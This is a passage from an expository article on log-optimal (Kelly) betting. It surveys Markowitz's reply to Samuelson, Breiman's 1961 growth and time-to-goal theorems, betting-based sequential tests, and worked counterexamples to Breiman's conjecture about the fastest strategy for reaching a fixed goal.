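Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, gave a more substantial reply, which Ziemba quotes. Like Kelly, he relied on the fact that the portfolio with the higher growth rate eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, which he thought was enough to say that it "does better" in the long run. He agreed that an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon need not choose it. He also agreed with Samuelson that if the utility function for final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer, the log-optimal strategy's expected utility does not even approach the best available.

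Markowitz then supposed that the investor's utility depends on the growth rate achieved, not on final wealth. Under this assumption, the log-optimal strategy is the best in the limit. By the law of large numbers, each strategy's achieved growth rate converges to a constant, so anyone who prefers faster growth will choose the strategy with the highest constant. The rare lucky runs that made blue attractive no longer matter, because even an enormous fortune corresponds to only a moderately higher growth rate.

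Such preferences are consistent but unusual in how they treat money at the end of a long game. An investor who turns $1 into $1 million over 100 periods has earned 14.8 percent a period. If he had ended with $2 million, he would have earned 15.6 percent. The growth rates are nearly the same, although the second result would let him spend twice as much.

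## Breiman's 1961 theorems: growth and time to a goal

Leo Breiman, a probabilist at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended Kelly's comparison to rivals whose bets can depend on past results. Breiman wrote that Kelly's paper had first made him curious about favorable games. He had already studied a business that divides its money each period among investments that can change between periods, in *Investment policies for expanding businesses optimal in a long-run sense* (1960).

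In the 1961 game, each round has one of finitely many outcomes with fixed probabilities, and the rounds are independent. The bets can overlap, as bets on red and on the number 7 do in roulette. A gambler who puts a fraction λⱼ of his fortune on bet j, at odds αⱼ, multiplies his fortune by

V = Σ λⱼαⱼ,

where the sum covers the bets that win. Money he keeps back counts as a bet that always wins and returns exactly the stake, so the fractions add up to one. W is the largest expected value of log V that any choice of fractions can give. The log-optimal strategy uses the maximizing fractions in every round, and W is its growth rate. Several choices of fractions may reach the maximum, but they all give the same V for every outcome.

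Breiman proved that a game is favorable exactly when W is positive. If W is positive, the log-optimal fortune goes to infinity by the law of large numbers. If W is zero, holding cash is log-optimal, so the log-optimal fortune stays constant, and the growth theorem below implies that no other strategy's fortune can go to infinity. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, gave a simpler test by showing that W is positive exactly when at least one of the available bets makes money on average.

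### Growth against any rival

Once rivals can change their bets, the growth rate is too coarse a measure. Finkelstein and Whitley point out that a fortune that stays at $1 and one that reaches e^√n dollars after n rounds both have a growth rate of zero, although the second exceeds $22,000 after 100 rounds. Breiman instead studied the ratio Sₙ/Sₙ*, where Sₙ is the rival's fortune after n rounds and Sₙ* is the log-optimal one, both starting from $1. He proved that, with probability one, this ratio converges to a finite limit, and that the expected value of the limit is at most one.

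The proof starts with a single round. Let V* be the factor from the log-optimal bets and V the factor from the rival's. If the log-optimal gambler moved a small share ε of his money to the rival's bets, his expected log return could not rise, so

E log(1 − ε + εV/V*) ≤ 0.

For small ε, the logarithm is approximately ε(V/V* − 1). Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives E(V/V*) ≤ 1. This holds whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the expected next value of Sₙ/Sₙ* is never higher than its present value. Such a sequence is called a supermartingale, or a martingale if the expected next value always equals the present one, as with a gambler's fortune in a fair game. By a standard theorem, a supermartingale that cannot go below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one.

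In the earlier example of an even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, the log-optimal stake is 20 percent of the bettor's fortune. If a rival bets everything each time, a win multiplies his fortune by 2 and the log-optimal bettor's by 1.2. The ratio of the rival's fortune to the log-optimal bettor's therefore goes from 1 to 5/3 with probability 0.6 and to zero otherwise, so its expected value is still one. After ten bets, the ratio is about 165 with probability 0.6 percent and zero otherwise. The expected value stays at one however many bets are made, even though the ratio eventually falls to zero with probability one.

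The expected ratio is just as uninformative about more sensible rivals. For a rival who stakes any fraction f of his fortune on this coin, it is

0.6(1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4(1 − f)/0.8 = 1.

Finkelstein and Whitley proved that this happens in many games, and they warned against concluding from E(Sₙ/Sₙ*) ≤ 1 that the log-optimal gambler does better "on the average". They also showed that the expected value of the reverse ratio, Sₙ*/Sₙ, is greater than one unless the rival's bets always have the same returns as the log-optimal ones. Against a rival who stakes 10 percent, it is 2.73 after 100 bets, even though the expected value of Sₙ/Sₙ* is still one. Their proofs hold for any number of rounds and any returns with a finite average.

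Breiman's inequality also limits the chance that a rival gets far ahead. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, show that the chance of a rival ever having λ times the log-optimal fortune is at most 1/λ. The rival who bets everything needs five straight wins to get ten times ahead, which has a 7.8 percent chance, within the 10 percent limit. Algoet and Cover also dropped the assumption that rounds are independent. Their investor maximizes the expected log return in each period given everything known so far, and the supermartingale argument still works. But a bound on the ratio does not answer Samuelson's objection, because an investor may care about the size of his fortune rather than how it compares with a rival's.

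The log-optimal gambler also does not necessarily overtake every rival. Suppose a rival stakes 10 percent on the first toss and 20 percent from then on. If he loses the first toss, which happens 40 percent of the time, he has 90 cents and the log-optimal gambler has 80. They stake the same fraction on every later toss, so the rival stays 12.5 percent ahead forever.

To find out which rivals fall hopelessly behind, Breiman defined a rival's shortfall in each round as W minus the expected log return of the rival's bets, which is never negative. He proved that, with probability one, Sₙ*/Sₙ goes to infinity exactly when the shortfalls add up to infinity. The theorem requires the rival's strategy to be nonterminating, meaning that he never makes a bet that could lose him everything. Without this condition, a rival could bet his whole fortune on the first toss and 20 percent afterwards. His first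 shortfall would be infinite, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet he would have a 60 percent chance of winning that toss and staying ahead.

Near the log-optimal stake, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Suppose one rival stakes 20 + 10/n percent on the nth toss and another stakes 20 + 10/√n percent. Both start at 30 percent, approach the log-optimal 20 percent, and have the same growth rate as the log-optimal gambler. The first rival's shortfalls have a finite sum, because the sum of 1/n² is finite, so his fortune ends up in a fixed proportion to the log-optimal one. The second rival's shortfalls shrink only like 1/n, which has an infinite sum, so he eventually falls behind by any given factor, although very slowly.

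### Time to a distant goal

Breiman's other main question was how long it takes to reach a goal. Let T(x) be the number of rounds a rival needs to multiply his starting money by at least x, and T*(x) the number for the log-optimal strategy. If wₙ is the rival's expected log return in round n, then as x grows

E T(x) − E T*(x) → (1/W) Σ (W − wₙ).

The rival's expected delay approaches his total shortfall divided by W as the goal gets more distant. This limit is zero only if his returns always match the log-optimal ones. A gambler who stakes 10 percent on the first 100 tosses of the 60 percent coin and 20 percent afterwards has a total shortfall of 0.509 in natural logarithms. W is 0.0201, so on average he reaches any very distant goal about 25 tosses later than the log-optimal gambler. If he stakes 10 percent forever, his delay grows without limit as the goal gets more distant.

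The reasoning rests on an identity due to Abraham Wald. If a gambler adds up independent log returns until the total reaches log x, the expected total equals the expected number of rounds times the average log return per round. For the log-optimal strategy, this means

W · E T*(x) = log x + expected overshoot,

where the overshoot is the amount by which the last win carries the logarithm of his fortune past the goal. No rival can average more than W per round, so he needs at least (log x)/W rounds on average. The overshoot is the difficult part of the proof, and it is the reason for Breiman's condition that the log returns be nonlattice, meaning that they are not all multiples of one number. A fortune that can only double or halve reaches 1,000 times and 1,024 times its starting value at the same moment, so the overshoot depends on exactly where the goal lies and never settles down. Breiman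 noted that coin tossing with a rational probability of winning always meets the condition.

A rival can reach nearer goals faster, but his advantage has a limit that does not depend on the goal or his strategy. With the 60 percent coin, the log-optimal gambler overshoots the goal by at most log 1.2 in log wealth, an amount he gains in about nine tosses on average.

Ignoring the overshoot, the expected time to reach a goal is the logarithm of the goal divided by the growth rate. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, also give a formula for how much the time varies around this average. For a gambler who wants 100 times his starting money from the 60 percent coin, the two formulas give:

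| Stake | Growth per toss | Average number of tosses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52% | 306 | 114 |
| 20% | 2.03% | 229 | 149 |
| 30% | 1.49% | 312 | 363 |

Staking too little and staking too much delay the goal by about the same time on average, but the time is far less predictable for the gambler who stakes 30 percent. Above a stake of about 39 percent, the growth rate is negative and his capital shrinks toward zero. Breiman credited Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with discovering this critical fraction. He saw their manuscript on gambling after finishing his own work. They had also proved nearly the same criterion for a favorable game.

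Breiman's gambler takes the odds as given. *Asymptotic minimization of expected time to reach* (2020) extends his result on time to a goal to a market game in which prices are not fixed from outside. In that game, investing in each asset in proportion to its expected share of the total payoff minimizes the expected time to reach a large fortune.

### The same race in statistical tests

Statisticians can test a hypothesis by betting against it. Suppose someone starts with $1 and bets on heads at even money. If the coin is fair, his expected wealth never rises above $1, so the chance that he ever reaches $100 is at most 1 percent. He can therefore check the results after every toss, reject the hypothesis of a fair coin as soon as he has $100, and still wrongly reject it at most 1 percent of the time. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, reaching $100 with the log-optimal stake takes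 about 229 tosses on average, as in the table. If he accepts a 5 percent risk of a false rejection, he has to reach only $20, which takes about 149 tosses.

The statistician does not know the coin's true bias, however, and so cannot calculate the log-optimal stake. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, showed that for a broad class of tests, a strategy that learns from the data can do almost as well when the permitted error rate, δ, is small. No betting strategy in the class can have an expected rejection time below log(1/δ)/W, and the ratio of the learning strategy's expected rejection time to this limit approaches 1 as δ shrinks. This holds if the gap between the strategy's log wealth and that of the best fixed split of money in hindsight grows more slowly than the number of observations.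 The proof also requires that the log returns not be too erratic.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, proved the converse. They start with a family of tests at ever stricter error rates, each of which rejects as fast as possible in the limit. They give each test a weight and add up the weights of the tests that have rejected so far. With suitable weights, this total is a valid measure of evidence and grows at the log-optimal rate. The tests must be fast on almost every run of data, because Ram and Ramdas show that the best possible expected rejection time is not enough.

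### A fixed number of tosses

Breiman also considered a gambler who has exactly n tosses of a favorable even-money coin and wants the best chance of reaching a goal. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of results, and because the bets pay even money, the gambler can stake 1/2ⁿ of the goal on any one sequence and have the full goal if it comes up. He should therefore cover as many sequences as his money allows, starting with the most likely ones, which have the most heads.

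With $400, three tosses and a goal of $800, he can afford four of the eight sequences, so he buys those with at least two heads. He stakes $200 on the first toss. If he wins, he has $600 and stakes $200 again, and if he loses that bet, he stakes his remaining $400 on the last toss. If he loses the first toss, he has to bet everything twice. The plan is the same for any coin that favors heads. With the 60 percent coin, he succeeds with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 if he bets everything on one toss. A log-optimal gambler cannot reach $800, because three wins in a row take him only to $691.

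Breiman proved that this disadvantage disappears in the long run. As n grows, the largest gap, over all starting fortunes, between the best possible chance of success and the log-optimal gambler's chance goes to zero. He concluded that the log-optimal strategy is a "uniformly good approximation to the optimal results". But the convergence is slow. A gambler who wants to multiply his money by 35 in 100 tosses of the 60 percent coin has at best a 54 percent chance of success, while log-optimal betting needs at least 64 heads and succeeds only 24 percent of the time. If the goal rises with the number of tosses so that the best chance stays near one half, the gap is still about 18 percentage points at 1,000 tosses and 8 at 10,000.

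### The fastest way to a fixed goal

Breiman could not find the strategy that reaches a given goal in the fewest tosses on average. The difficulty is again the overshoot, since money beyond the goal is useless to the gambler. According to *An Investment Strategy with Overshoot Rebates*, a paper in Management Science, log-optimal betting would be the fastest strategy for every goal if the gambler received a time rebate for overshooting. Without rebates, it is generally not the fastest, and the best strategy differs significantly from it mainly near the end.

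Breiman conjectured a simple solution, which he said expressed "a moderate faith in the simplicity of things". The gambler bets log-optimally below some threshold and, above it, stakes just enough to reach the goal with one win. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, tested such strategies on the 60 percent coin, using whole-dollar stakes. A gambler who starts with $100 and stakes about a tenth of his money leaves with $200 or nothing after 44.9 rounds on average. If he instead stakes just enough to reach $200 once he has $160, the average falls to 43.8 rounds, with almost no added risk of ruin. They compared only a few kinds of strategy, so their results do not show whether a threshold strategy is optimal.

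*How Not to Win a Million Dollars* (Hayes, 2011) disproved the conjecture for a different game. The gambler wins with probability 2/3, and a winning $1 bet makes a profit of $2. The log-optimal stake is half his fortune, which then doubles or halves. Each doubling takes three rounds on average, so he needs an average of six rounds to reach the goal from a quarter of it. Hayes proved that no strategy is faster from that starting point.

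Suppose the goal is $3,600 and he has $1,400, or 7/18 of it. Under a threshold strategy, his first bet can only be $1,100, which reaches the goal if he wins, or the log-optimal $700. Hayes found a first bet that is better than either of these.

| First stake | Fortune after a win | Fortune after a loss | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $3,600 | $300 | 14/3 |
| $700 | $2,800 | $700 | 14/3 |
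| $500 | $2,400 | $900 | 13/3 |

If he loses the $500 bet, he has a quarter of the goal and needs six more rounds on average. If he wins, he has $2,400 and stakes $600 on the next round. That bet either takes him to the goal or leaves him with $1,800, one doubling away, so he needs two rounds on average from $2,400. The average total is therefore 1 + (2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 6 = 13/3 rounds. The $500 stake is better because it leaves him with amounts from which he can reach the goal without overshooting.

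Breiman had stated his conjecture for even-money coin tossing, which Hayes's game is not. But the same idea gives a counterexample at even money when the probability of winning is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.809. The log-optimal stake is then 61.8 percent. A win multiplies the fortune by 1.618 and a loss divides it by 1.618², so one loss exactly cancels two wins. Log-optimal betting takes 2.34 tosses on average to raise the fortune by a factor of 1.618.

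Suppose the goal is $10,000 and the gambler starts with about $5,225. Under a threshold strategy, he can only go straight for the goal or bet log-optimally. If he goes for the goal, a loss leaves him with $451, from which any strategy needs at least 15 more tosses on average, so his expected total is at least 3.88. If he bets log-optimally, he needs 2.34 tosses on average to reach $8,455 and at least 1.24 more to get the win he still needs, for a total of at least 3.58. But if he stakes $2,865, he will have either $8,090 or $2,361. From $8,090 he goes for the goal, and a loss leaves him with $6,180, which is the goal divided by 1.618. From $2,361, which is the goal divided by 1.618 three times, he bets log-optimally. His expected total is 3.51 tosses, less than either threshold choice allows, so the conjecture also fails for this coin. The calculation relies on the special relation between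 a win and a loss and does not settle the matter for other coins, such as the 60 percent one.
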